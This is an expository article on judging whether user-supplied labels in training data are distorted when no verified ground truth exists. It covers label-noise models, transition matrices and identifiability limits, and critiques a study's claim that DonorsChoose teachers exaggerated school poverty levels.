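# Detecting Untrustworthy User-Provided Labels Without Verified Ground Truth

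## What distorted labels are and why they are hard to check

In supervised learning, a program called a classifier learns to sort items, such as photographs or product reviews, from examples that people have already labeled. It does this by finding features of the items that predict their labels. Traditionally the labels came from experts or paid annotators, but many now come from website users, who describe the things they sell and rate the things they buy. These labels are cheap and plentiful, but the users who supply them often stand to gain from a particular label. A distorted label is one that differs from the true label because of the user's interest or bias. Distorted labels are hard to find because usually nobody has the true labels to compare them with.

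On a website for selling old baseball cards, for example, each seller might upload a photo and a description, then fill in two boxes: the player's team and the card's condition, which can be poor, good or mint. Each box is a label field, or one column of labels in the dataset, and poor, good and mint are the classes of the condition field. Sellers have a reason to overstate the condition, because mint cards sell for more, but no evident reason to misstate the team, since buyers search by it. The team field can therefore serve as a reference field to compare the suspect condition field against.

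Checking whether the condition labels are true requires an oracle, a source that can supply an item's true label on request. Professional graders can do this for baseball cards, for a fee. In *Price, Quality and Reputation*, Jin and Kato bought ungraded cards in internet auctions, half from sellers who claimed high quality and half from sellers who claimed little or nothing, and had professionals grade them. They found that some buyers had believed claims that were not credible and had paid more without getting better cards.

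Few datasets can be checked this way, since buying the items in a million listings is impractical. Without verified labels, a researcher can only measure how often a classifier agrees with what users recorded. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses "risk" for a classifier's error rate against labels known to be correct, and "disagreement rate" for the same calculation on labels that may be wrong. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 80%, and the researcher can't tell from that score whether the mistakes are in the classifier's predictions or in the labels.

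### Error, disagreement and distortion

Plenty of labels look wrong without anyone having distorted them. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research to separate the causes. When person *i* labels item *j* on occasion *t*, they write the result as

Y*ᵢⱼₜ* = μ*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

Here μ is the true label, β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is a stable tendency of the person, and σ is temporary noise such as fatigue. When the labels are classes rather than quantities, the sum represents a hidden propensity to give the correct label. A blurred photo of a card raises β. A seller who never learned what "mint" means has a large ρ. If a seller clicks the wrong box because they are tired, that error is part of σ.

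The model assumes one truth for everybody. That is doubtful for some tasks, so Chew and colleagues also let the truth vary by person, μ*ᵢⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*, where δ is a steady difference in interpretation. For example, two people may permanently disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive without either making a mistake. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025) call such legitimate disagreement human label variation and reserve "error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misclick or a misread instruction. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared or rated AI answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error.

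A label is distorted when the user knowingly enters something other than what they believe, as when a seller can see that a card is merely good, understands the question, and enters "mint". *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) draws a similar distinction between honest users, who label data as they think it should be labelled, and strategic users, who choose labels for their effect on what the system learns. The motive need not be money. In the survey of paid online annotators reported in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 79.6% of respondents said they would answer untruthfully if a question felt like a violation of privacy, and 52.0% reported giving untruthful answers about age. *What Impacts the Quality of the User Answers* (2024), a study of people labelling their own daily activities, lists social disapproval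 among the known reasons for leaving an activity out.

Chew and colleagues put steady personal leanings, including ideological ones, under ρ in their equation. Distortion does not always fit there, because a seller who exaggerates only on expensive cards has no constant leaning. That exaggeration depends on the person and the item together. Estimating the terms separately also requires several people to label the same item or one person to label it twice, but each card on the website has one seller, who labelled it once.

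Asking people to review their own labels doesn't help much either. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) reports that its field lacks both a theory and workable procedures for telling error from plausible variation. In the study, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they judged the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were, and a label counted as an error if its own author now rejected it. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but a seller who knowingly mislabeled an item "mint" would presumably confirm the label.

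### How label noise varies

Researchers call wrong labels of any origin label noise, and they classify it by what the probability of a wrong label depends on. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes label noise with a transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded class for each true class. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong, and the rates the paper collects for real-world datasets range from 8.0% to 38.5%.

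Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance τ of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With three classes and τ = 0.3, a mint card has a 70% chance of the label "mint" and a 15% chance each of "good" and "poor". Under class-dependent noise, the chances differ from one true class to the next. Here is an invented matrix for sellers who only ever exaggerate:

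| True condition | Recorded "poor" | Recorded "good" | Recorded "mint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Good | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Mint | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Applied to 1,000 cards, of which 300 are poor, 500 good and 200 mint, it gives a noise rate of 29.5%. That is almost the same as in the uniform case, but it distorts the labels differently. The dataset now has 405 cards labeled "mint", fewer than half of them truly mint, and 180 labeled "poor", all of them truly poor. Uniform noise would have produced 260 "mint" and 315 "poor" labels, with some false labels in both groups.

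In feature-dependent noise, which Song and colleagues call instance-dependent, the chance of a wrong label also varies with the item itself. For example, perhaps 10% of the sellers of good cards claim "mint" when the photo is sharp, but 70% do when it is too blurred for a buyer to dispute the claim.

Motivated distortion usually follows one of these last two patterns. People with something to gain err in the direction of the gain, whereas under uniform noise the direction of sellers' errors would be random. How far they go probably depends on the item's price and the risk of being caught, which both vary by listing.

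The difference affects learning. Suppose there are two classes and every label flips with the same probability η, below one half. A classifier whose true error rate is R then disagrees with the recorded labels at the rate η + (1 − 2η)R. If η is 0.2, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% disagree with 23% and 26% of the labels. Both look worse than they are, but the better one still disagrees less, which is why, as Diochnos explains, a learner can still succeed by picking the rule that disagrees least with the data. The blurred photos break this ordering. A classifier that calls those good cards "mint" agrees with 70% of their sellers and is wrong every time, while one that grades them correctly agrees with at most 30%.

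Papers on label noise use the abbreviations NCAR, NAR and NNAR for labels that are noisy completely at random, at random and not at random, but they differ on the last two. Uniform noise is always NCAR. Diochnos uses NAR for random noise that depends on an item's features and reserves NNAR for an adversary who deliberately picks the wrong labels. The older taxonomy of Frénay and Verleysen puts feature-dependent noise under NNAR.

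### Scores and embeddings

Work on this problem often uses precision, recall, F1 and macro-F1. Suppose a classifier predicts "mint" for 100 cards, and 80 of those carry the recorded label "mint". Its precision for that class is 0.80. If the dataset has 160 cards recorded as mint, the classifier has found half of them, so its recall is 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.62. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so scores of 0.62, 0.80 and 0.40 give a macro-F1 of 0.61. Because a rare class counts as much as a common one, a classifier cannot get a high macro-F1 by always guessing the most common label.

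AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks items. An AUC of 0.9 means that, nine times in ten, the classifier gives a randomly drawn "mint" card a higher mint score than a randomly drawn card with another label. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Researchers usually compute metrics like this by cross-validation, which tests a classifier only on items it wasn't trained on. With 1,000 cards and ten folds, they train on 900, test on the other 100, and repeat until every card has been in a test set once.

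An embedding represents an item as a list of numbers, perhaps 300 for a seller's description, so that similar items lie close together. Embeddings can be computed without labels, which makes them useful for checking labels.

### Searching for wrong labels and judging whole fields

Finding the wrong labels in a field is a separate problem from deciding whether the field can be trusted at all. A field with 5% distorted labels may be usable once the worst are removed. If most of the labels are distorted, there is no reliable majority to compare the rest with, and it may be best not to use the field. A field can also be suspicious when no one can tell which of its labels are false, as when 405 out of 1,000 cards are labeled mint.

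Older methods look for individual wrong labels. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, used cross-validation to train three kinds of classifier and compared each one's predictions on items it had not seen with the recorded labels. A majority filter discarded every item for which at least two of the three predictions differed from the recorded label, and a consensus filter discarded only those for which all three did.

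They tested this by planting errors between classes that experts thought easy to confuse. On satellite data for 3,398 places, with 14.2% of the training labels corrupted, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest known item reached 76.5% accuracy without filtering and 85.0% after the majority filter, compared with 87.3% before any corruption. However, the majority filter also threw out 20% of the good items and kept 18% of the bad ones. The consensus filter threw out only 7% of the good items but kept 42% of the bad ones. Voting works best when the classifiers make independent mistakes, and theirs evidently overlapped. One classifier alone threw out 24% of the good items, so three independent ones with that rate would all reject the same good item only about 1.4% of the time, well below the consensus filter's 7%.

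The filter depends on a reliable base classifier, which it has to train on the same labels it is checking. In another of Brodley and Friedl's datasets, which graded bushfire danger in Australia from 1 (no fire) to 8, the filter failed even before they added any errors. The majority vote kept about 49 of the 972 training days with a fire. Brodley and Friedl conjectured that either the weather measurements could not distinguish the grades, or the grades were too subjective for an accurate filter. They could not tell which, and any attempt to infer bad labels from bad predictions faces the same ambiguity.

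Distortion makes labels harder to check because the errors are systematic. Brodley and Friedl warn that when one mechanism labels all the data, the test items contain the same systematic errors as the training items, so high accuracy may only show that a classifier has learned the errors well. Among the good cards with blurred photos, 70% of sellers claim "mint", so a classifier will learn to predict "mint" and the filter will discard the honest 30%. Farhadkhani and colleagues similarly object that methods for defending against malicious participants usually assume an honest majority, which fails if most users are strategic.

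In *A Pitfall of Learning from User-generated Data*, Nemoto and Jain (2020) call a whole field "objective" if its labels are as reliable as an expert's, and "subjective" if they are open to bias and manipulation by the user. (They write "subjective class", using "class" to mean the field.) They argue that mislabelling in a subjective field follows a coherent pattern, which makes it hard to build the base classifier that a filter requires. They wanted practitioners to be able to recognise such a field without an oracle, before wasting effort on it.

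The preprint emphasizes that users may give incorrect labels to get more out of the system. The abstract of the journal version, Nemoto and Jain (2021), instead describes users who are unable to give correct labels, or whose labels contain human bias. This change widens "subjective" to cover honest error as well as distortion. The term was already broad, because Nemoto and Jain apply it both to a school's poverty level, which has a right answer that official statistics could in principle supply, and to a customer's star rating, which records an opinion that an outsider can't correct from three stars to four.

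Their main dataset comes from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers in American public schools ask the public to fund classroom projects. Each of its 1,201,597 projects has a written appeal and fields that include grade level, subject area and poverty level. They treated grade level and subject area as objective and poverty level as subjective, reasoning that teachers gain by overstating need, although the platform, not the teachers, appears to have set the poverty level. They compared how well classifiers predict each field, plotted the embedded texts coloured by label, and applied their own measure, the Normalized Feature Indicative Score (NFIS). They then tried the same checks on star ratings from Amazon and Yelp.

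## Find out who set each label and what they stood to gain

The cheapest way to check a label field is to find out where its values came from. This takes some reading but no classifier, and it can settle the matter early, because users can't distort a label they never entered. There are five things to find out. For the baseball card site, they would be:

1. Who entered the value? Sellers might pick the condition themselves, or the site might copy it from a professional grader's certificate.
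2. Could users change it? A seller who can overwrite a copied grade is as free to exaggerate as one who typed it in.
3. What was the default? If the form opens with "mint" already selected, some "mint" labels come from sellers who never looked at the box.
4. What did each choice earn? "Mint" raises the price, but it may also bring more refund claims, which would discourage exaggeration.
5. Did the definitions change? If the site once had a single "good" grade and later split it in two, older cards may look mislabeled beside newer ones.

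A researcher can often find the answers in the site's help pages, its developer documentation, or a data dictionary, which explains each column of a dataset. Filling in the form also works, but only for the current rules. For earlier years, the best sources are archived pages and older papers about the site.

Nemoto and Jain's main example appears to have gone wrong at this step.

### The claim that teachers exaggerated

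Nemoto and Jain describe the poverty level on DonorsChoose as a label that teachers chose. To show that teachers had chosen falsely, they compared it with a "true" level based on the Census Bureau's estimates for 2017. For each school, they took the share of children aged 5 to 17 in the surrounding school district whose families were below the federal poverty line. They counted a share of up to 25% as low poverty, 25–50% as moderate, 50–75% as high and anything above that as highest.

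Only 3.24% of the projects labeled "highest poverty" had that level by the census calculation, and more than 90% came out as low or moderate. About 95% of the "low poverty" labels matched. Nemoto and Jain put the overall error rate above 95%, compared with an average of 5% that they cite for ordinary data. They concluded that the labels were unreliable because teachers gained by claiming more poverty, but they offered no evidence for this motive, writing only that it was "not hard to assume".

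An error rate that high is a reason to doubt the comparison. If the census calculation were right, every teacher who knew the school's true level and reported it honestly would have matched it, so at most one project in twenty could have come from such a teacher.

### Who set the poverty level

DonorsChoose says in an undated blog post that it assigns each school's poverty level itself, using data from an external provider. According to *What do poverty levels mean?*, another of its undated posts, the level depends on the share of students who qualify for free or reduced-price lunch, a federal benefit mainly for children from low-income families. DSSG's *Class Project Details*, course material that includes a data dictionary for the DonorsChoose files, lists the levels as "low" if 0–9% of students qualify, "moderate" at 10–39%, "high" at 40–64% and "highest" from 65% up.

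According to DonorsChoose's current help page, the lunch data comes from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency, by way of a company called MDR Education. Teachers can't remove the poverty level from a project. To correct it, they have to send an official report or government web page with the right percentage, or get their principal to email the official figure. The platform's documentation for programmers fits this account, since *School Pages* lists the poverty level as part of the school's record, along with its address.

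These rules might be newer than the projects that Nemoto and Jain studied. Their 1.2 million projects seem to come from a public release covering 2002 to 2016, which Mota, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) also analyzed in *On the Desiderata for Online Altruism*. The blog post that explains the levels quotes income limits from the 2011–12 school year, which is weak evidence of its date because the current help page still quotes them. But DonorsChoose's *JSON Requests*, a guide to querying the site automatically, lists the 40% and 65% cut-offs alongside an example dated August 2014. Meer (2013), in *Effects of the Price of Charitable Giving*, described the project pages in similar terms. Teachers chose supplies and wrote several paragraphs about their students' needs, while the poverty level appeared with the school's location as information about the school.

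It is less clear how the platform set levels in its first decade. The site was relatively small before 2009, according to *Donor Retention in Online Crowdfunding Communities* (Althoff and Leskovec, 2015), so the uncertainty probably affects few of the projects.

The best evidence is in the labels themselves. Mota and colleagues compared the platform's levels with the percentage of students in each district who qualified for subsidized lunch. The four levels corresponded to about 0–10%, 10–40%, 40–70% and 70–100%. These bands are close to the platform's published ones, although the comparison is coarse because it uses districts rather than schools. Teachers who picked whichever level would attract the most money would be unlikely to produce this match. Even if teachers did enter the levels, they seem to have entered them correctly.

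The platform therefore very likely set the levels, which would make Nemoto and Jain's example a false alarm. This is an inference from documents and a coarse chart, since nobody has traced the individual values in their file. Anyone with the file could test it by comparing teachers who posted from the same school in the same month. Their levels should nearly always match if the platform set them, but would sometimes differ if teachers chose for themselves. The file also has each school's NCES number, so a researcher could look up the school's lunch figures for the year of each project and check whether the 10, 40 and 65% cut-offs reproduce the recorded level. DonorsChoose (2025) has since archived a longer run of data, with 2,149,817 projects posted between September 2002 and June 2019. Access to the teachers' longer texts is restricted, but neither test needs them.

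### What a higher level would have earned

Teachers stood to gain from a higher poverty level. Althoff and Leskovec report that, by default, the site put projects at the top of the page if they came from high-poverty schools and were close to their funding target. Donors could also choose to sort by poverty.

Mota and colleagues measured how much this sort of display can affect donations. They gave 150 paid online participants a virtual $100 each to donate on a working copy of the site, and paid them a bonus of one cent for every virtual dollar they kept. The highest-poverty schools received 18% of donations from the group that saw the ordinary design, which showed the poverty level only on a project's own page. They received 52% from a group that saw the level in the list of projects, and 82% from a group whose list put the poorest schools first.

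On the real site, a district's poverty level seems to have made little difference to whether projects reached their funding target. Between 69% and 76% did at every poverty level, with slightly lower rates in poorer districts. A higher poverty label may still have helped a project. Teachers in wealthier districts brought in a larger share of their donations through their own referral links, which could have canceled out an advantage the label gave poorer schools.

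So Nemoto and Jain's assumption about the motive was reasonable, although the size of the reward is uncertain. But teachers apparently had no way to act on that motive by changing the labels. They could exaggerate in the written appeals, which would distort the text a classifier learns from but leave the label unchanged.

### Why accurate labels failed the census comparison

The platform and Nemoto and Jain used the same four names for different things:

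| Level | Platform: students in the school who qualify for subsidized lunch | Nemoto and Jain: children in the district below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–9% | 0–25% |
| Moderate | 10–39% | 25–50% |
| High | 40–64% | 50–75% |
| Highest | 65% or more | 75–100% |

Many children who qualify for subsidized lunch are not in poverty by the federal definition. Lunch is free for families with incomes up to 130% of the poverty line and cheaper for those up to 185%. Some other children, such as those in foster care, also qualify. In *Free or reduced price lunch*, a post for NCES, Snyder and Musu-Gillette (2015) warn readers not to confuse the two measures. In 2012, just over half of public school students qualified for subsidized lunch, but only 22% were in poverty. A school that matched both national figures would be "high poverty" on the platform and "low poverty" under Nemoto and Jain's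 rule, a two-level difference that arises without anyone lying.

The cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75% come from NCES, which applies them to the share of students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch. NCES's *Concentration of Public School Students Eligible for Free or Reduced-Price Lunch* (2023), the current version of a page that Nemoto and Jain cite, defines a high-poverty school as one where more than 75% of students are eligible. Nemoto and Jain quote this definition correctly, but then substitute the census poverty rate for the lunch figure.

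EdBuild, a nonprofit that studied school funding, published lunch and poverty figures for several cities, taking the poverty rates from the same census program. Applying each scale to these districts as a whole gives the following levels:

| District | Subsidized lunch | Level on the platform's scale | Children in poverty | Level on the census scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | about 59% | High | 31.4% | Moderate |
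| Houston | over 79% | Highest | 33.6% | Moderate |
| Hartford | 85% | Highest | 40% | Moderate |
| New Haven | 66% | Highest | 31% | Moderate |
| Bridgeport | 100% | Highest | 28% | Moderate |

None of the five match. Hartford has the most child poverty of the five, and its rate would still have to nearly double to reach "highest" on the census scale. A "highest poverty" label would almost certainly have failed this comparison no matter who chose it.

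The comparison also tends to make accurate labels look exaggerated. Children below the poverty line qualify for subsidized lunch, so in any group of children, the poverty rate can't be higher than the share who qualify. Nemoto and Jain's cut-offs are also higher than the platform's at every step. If both scales describe the same children, the census level can therefore never be higher than the platform's. For example, in a school that the platform calls "moderate", at most 39% of students qualify for subsidized lunch, so at most 39% are in poverty, and the school is moderate or low on the census scale.

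This also explains why the "low poverty" labels matched. If fewer than 10% of a school's students qualify, fewer than 10% are in poverty, so the school is low on both scales. Nemoto and Jain interpreted the same numbers as showing that teachers who said "low" were telling the truth and most of the others were overstating their need. People who distort labels tend to do so in their own favor, but here the choice of measure was enough to produce that pattern.

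Some of the mismatch must also come from comparing schools with districts. A well-off school can be in a poor district, which would explain why a few "low" labels failed, and a very poor school can be in an average district. Nemoto and Jain limited their charts of the two distributions to districts with no more than two schools in the dataset, perhaps for this reason. That only helps if those districts have few other schools, and many schools may be missing from the dataset because none of their teachers posted a project. The dates don't match either, since the poverty rates are for 2017 and the projects are apparently from 2002 to 2016.

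### Defaults and changed definitions

The levels can be wrong even though teachers didn't set them. In the blog post about its external data, DonorsChoose announced a large update and admitted that missing or inaccurate data had previously left high-poverty schools underrepresented. Those errors understated poverty, the opposite of what Nemoto and Jain suspected.

The platform's policy was to write "Poverty Data Unavailable" when it had no reliable lunch figures for a school. However, all 160,559 projects in Nemoto and Jain's breakdown of their training labels have one of the four levels. Nemoto and Jain may have dropped the projects without a level, or the platform may have filled the gaps before releasing the data. If the platform filled them with a default, some of the labels could be wrong for a reason unrelated to anyone's interests.

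The definitions have changed too. DonorsChoose now uses five bands, the lowest starting at 30% and the highest at 90%. What counts as qualifying for lunch also changed in 2013, when, according to EdBuild, a new federal rule let schools with many needy students offer subsidized lunch to everyone without checking each family. Bridgeport adopted this early, which is how it reached 100% with less child poverty than Hartford. For such schools, DonorsChoose now estimates the lunch figure by multiplying the share of students the government has already identified as eligible by 1.6, so 50% becomes 80%.

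As a result, two projects from the same school could have different levels because of when their teachers posted them, even if the families were equally poor. Pooling the years would make this look like inconsistent labeling. Plotting how often each class occurs by month is a useful first check, since a sudden jump across many schools suggests that a rule changed.

### Check the substitute for the truth

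Nemoto and Jain's paper appears to have no published reply or correction. The journal abstract drops the claim about users' motives without explanation. The comparison with census data matters for the rest of their work because it was their evidence that the poverty level was distorted. They then treated the classifier, plot and NFIS results for that field as signs of distortion.

Researchers without ground truth often use a substitute, such as the census figures, and they need to check it as carefully as the labels. It has to measure the same quantity as the label, for the same unit and period, with the same cut-offs. The census figures differed on all four. Researchers can catch such differences by testing the substitute against values known to be honestly reported. Nemoto and Jain could have taken official lunch figures for a few dozen schools, worked out the platform's level for each,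 and compared those levels with the census ones. Most would not have matched, even though no teacher had set the levels.

The official lunch figures may not be fully reliable either. Families have traditionally qualified based on income, and both they and their schools can benefit when more children qualify. The New Mexico Legislature's *Alternative Methods for Including At-Risk Students in the At-Risk Index* reports that the developers of the state's formula for funding at-risk students considered using lunch eligibility and rejected it for "excessive manipulability". The search for who set a label should therefore go past the platform to whoever first supplied the information. Tax data make it possible to check lunch eligibility, and *Capturing more than poverty* (2017) linked the school records of every eighth grader in a California district to their household's tax data.

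## Work out what the data could reveal in principle

If users set the labels and had something to gain, the next step is to check the data for signs of distortion. Even with unlimited records, features and recorded labels alone do not determine how many labels are wrong. Every check therefore depends on some further assumption, and most of the usual assumptions are doubtful when users have a motive to mislabel.

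### Different truths behind the same records

Suppose a website lists equal numbers of sleeved cards and loose cards, and the sleeve is the only feature. Sellers choose between "mint" and "not mint". They record "mint" for 70% of the sleeved cards and 30% of the loose ones. At least four explanations fit these figures exactly:

| Explanation | Sleeved cards truly mint | Loose cards truly mint | What sellers do | Wrong labels |
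|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 70% | 30% | Always record the truth | 0% |
| Random slips | 100% | 0% | Record the wrong label 30% of the time | 30% |
| Exaggeration | 57% | 0% | Call 30% of the other cards "mint" | 21% |
| Bolder exaggeration with sleeves | 0% | 0% | Call 70% of sleeved and 30% of loose cards "mint" | 50% |

If sellers are honest, the sleeve is only a rough guide to condition. If they make random mistakes, the sleeve is an exact guide and the labels are unreliable. A million more listings would make the 70% and 30% estimates more precise, but they wouldn't help us choose between the rows.

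Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, write the relation between true and recorded labels as

P(recorded *j* | *x*) = Σ*ᵢ* *Tᵢⱼ* · P(true *i* | *x*)

Here *x* stands for an item's features, and *Tᵢⱼ* is the entry of the transition matrix for true class *i* and recorded class *j*. With two classes, this becomes

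recorded share of "mint" = (1 − *a*)*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of cards that are truly mint, *a* is the chance that a mint card gets the label "not mint", and *b* is the chance that another card gets the label "mint". For sleeved cards under exaggeration, the sum is 1 × 0.57 + 0.3 × 0.43 = 0.70.

Researchers can observe only the left side. Sleeved and loose cards give two equations with four unknowns: *a*, *b* and a value of *p* for each group. A third kind of card would add one equation and one unknown, so there would still be two more unknowns than equations. If *a* and *b* also vary with the features, each kind of card adds one equation and three unknowns. The equations always have a solution in which the recorded shares are the true ones and all the error rates are zero. An analysis of features and single labels therefore cannot refute the claim that every user was honest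 without further assumptions.

Most methods for estimating the matrix assume that errors depend only on the true class, an assumption that *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) describes as standard. It fails if sellers exaggerate more when the photo is blurred. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows error rates to vary with the item, but requires *a* + *b* to be below 1 for every item so that the recorded label stays informative about the true one. This condition doesn't determine the noise rate either, because all four rows of the table can meet it.

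Nemoto and Jain's data has the same ambiguity. If a classifier can't predict a school's poverty level from a teacher's appeal, the label may be wrong, or the appeal may contain little information about how many students qualify for subsidized lunch.

Users who can invent items as well as labels make the problem worse. In a card version of a proof by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos presents, two grading rules agree on all the common cards but disagree on a rare type that makes up 10% of listings. Someone able to replace one listing in eleven uses those replacements for fake listings of the rare type, always with the wrong label. The rare type then appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is correct, so no amount of data can reveal the correct rule.

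### Errors that leave no trace

If every seller used "mint" for good cards and "good" for mint ones, the records would look exactly like those of honest sellers on a site where the words had the opposite meanings, and a classifier could still predict the labels perfectly. To rule this out, researchers usually assume that sellers give cards in each condition the correct label more often than any other label, but this may be false for sellers who have a motive to mislabel.

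A shared motive is more likely to merge classes. Suppose all sellers of good cards call them "mint". The transition matrix then has identical rows for good and mint cards, and the recorded share of "mint" is the share of good cards plus the share of mint ones. A site with 10% mint cards and 60% good ones would produce the same labels as a site with the figures reversed. The labels would also look very consistent, because all the sellers follow the same pattern.

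A researcher can discover this kind of distortion only from outside information, such as the share of cards that professional graders usually find to be mint. On DonorsChoose, for example, the pattern of texts and labels could not have shown which range of poverty "highest" referred to.

### Items whose true class is certain

A researcher can choose between the explanations by finding anchor points, which are items that certainly belong to a particular class. For cards that are certainly mint, *p* is 1 and the recorded share of "mint" is 1 − *a*, so the researcher can calculate *a* from the labels. Suppose the researcher knows from another source that all the sleeved cards are mint. Since 30% of them have the label "not mint", *a* is 30%. If the researcher also knows that none of the loose cards are mint, *b* is 30% too, and random slips are the only explanation left.

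The researcher then has to assume that these rates apply to every other card. That is doubtful when users have a motive to lie, because anchor points are clear-cut cases, where a false label is easiest to spot. In the earlier example, 10% of the sellers of good cards claimed "mint" when the photo was sharp, compared with 70% when it was blurred. Anchor points would probably come from the sharp photos and give an error rate of 10%. If half the photos are blurred, the overall rate is 40%. *MIND* (2026) tries to handle such differences by assuming that items share a few patterns of error, each with its own matrix. That might allow separate rates for sharp and blurred photos, but the researcher still has to assume that the data separates the patterns cleanly.

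Researchers often have no list of anchor points, so for each recorded label they use the items that a classifier rates most likely to have it. According to *Dual T* (2020), this has a theoretical guarantee only for two classes. Even then, the guarantee requires anchor points to exist. In the sleeve example, the procedure would pick sleeved cards as the mint anchors and return an error rate of 30%, even if every seller were honest.

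The result also depends on how well the classifier estimates probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks are especially overconfident when trained on noisy labels. If a network gave sleeved cards a 95% chance of the label "mint" instead of 70%, the estimated error rate would fall from 30% to 5%.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) replaces anchor points with a weaker condition called mutual irreducibility. It holds if neither class's distribution is a mixture that includes the other's. Some kinds of item must therefore belong almost exclusively to one class and other kinds almost exclusively to the other, although no single item's class has to be certain. For example, two bell curves with the same spread but different centers meet the condition, because each class dominates at one end. If one curve is wider, it dominates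 at both ends and the condition fails.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the labels are mostly right on average, exactly one solution meets this condition, and it is the one with the most noise. In the sleeve example, 70% of the cards recorded as "mint" are sleeved, and 30% of those recorded as "not mint" are. The largest share of either group that could be a copy of the other is *r* = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7. Because the example is symmetrical, their formula for the share of wrong labels reduces to *r* ÷ (1 + *r*), which gives 30%.

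This makes the result more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate. As long as errors depend only on the true class, the noise rate in the example can be anywhere from 0% to 30%. If sellers also never understate a card's condition, the limit falls to 21%. But mutual irreducibility requires some kind of card to be exclusively mint, and in the example none is if sellers never understate condition. A researcher who assumed mutual irreducibility would therefore conclude that 30% of the "not mint" labels belonged to mint cards, whose sellers had acted against their own interest. Blanchard and colleagues developed their method for radiation detectors, where stray particles contaminate the training samples and nobody has a motive to mislabel them. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (2017) extends mutual irreducibility to more than two classes.

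Another option is to assume a formula for how the true classes depend on the features. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that a suitable formula can make the noise rates recoverable without anchor points. Suppose the chance of a card being mint follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 as its corners get sharper. If the recorded share of "mint" levels off at 80%, the missing 20% must be errors. However, the true curve might also level off at 80%, perhaps because a card with sharp corners can still have a crease on the back. Zhang, Tian and Li also assume that errors don't depend on the features, so their method doesn't solve the problem of blurred photos.

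### Several labels for the same item

Labels from several people can separate ambiguous items from unreliable labels. Suppose three people independently label every sleeved card. If the cards vary in condition and everyone is honest, the three always agree, so 70% of the cards get three "mint" labels and 30% get none. If all the cards are mint but each label has a 30% chance of being wrong, 34% get three "mint" labels, 3% get none, and 63% get a mixture.

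Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that three labels per item are necessary and sufficient to recover the matrix for items with given features. The labels must be informative, have the same error rates, and be independent given the true class. With two classes, the number is three because there are three unknowns, *p*, *a* and *b*, and each additional label provides one more independent figure about how often people agree. Even three labels don't determine which class is which, so they can't reveal a consistent renaming.

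On the card website, each card has only one seller and one label. More labels wouldn't help much if the people who gave them had the same motive. If a card's owner, its previous owner and a business partner all overstate its condition because it's valuable, they will agree with each other just as honest people would.

Other label fields can sometimes take the place of repeated labels. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) studies items with several yes-or-no tags, such as "sea", "blue" and "dolphin". It proves that three noisy tags are enough to recover the error rates of one of them if the other two are independent given its true value, but not if they are dependent. Sellers who overstate a card's condition may well overstate its rarity and value too, which would break this independence.

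Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, borrow the extra labels from similar items. They assume that an item and its two nearest neighbors have the same true class, and that their labels are wrong independently of one another. If *p* is the overall share of mint cards, the share of trios with three "mint" labels is then

*p*(1 − *a*)³ + (1 − *p*)*b*³

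If half the cards are mint and 30% of labels are wrong, 18.5% of trios have three "mint" labels. The equation behind this figure can be combined with similar ones for single labels and pairs to solve for all three unknowns.

But honest sellers in the sleeve example would produce the same figure. A sleeved card's neighbors are other sleeved cards, and if their condition varies, 0.7³ of these trios have three "mint" labels. For loose cards, the proportion is 0.3³. The average is again 18.5%, so the method would estimate a noise rate of 30% even though no labels were wrong. It can't distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable labels because it assumes that similar items have the same class.

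How realistic that assumption is depends on the features. Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes whose true labels are available. When a network had learned its features from correct labels, 99.99% of photos had the same class as both neighbors. That fell to about 88% when 20% of the training labels were wrong, and to about 79% when 40% were. Nobody can measure these figures without true labels. Motivated users cause a further problem. Blurred photos probably have other blurred photos as neighbors, so if most sellers who post them exaggerate, the false labels will match their neighbors' labels.

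### A limit on the noise rate

Sometimes an outside source puts an upper limit on the noise rate. Suppose an audit shows that at most 10% of labels are wrong, and that the errors are uniform. In the sleeve example, the best classifier calls every sleeved card "mint" and every loose card "not mint", and it disagrees with 30% of the labels. Label noise of at most 10% cannot explain all of that disagreement, so the classifier must be wrong about at least 25% of the cards. The feature is therefore much less informative than it would have to be for random slips to explain the disagreement.

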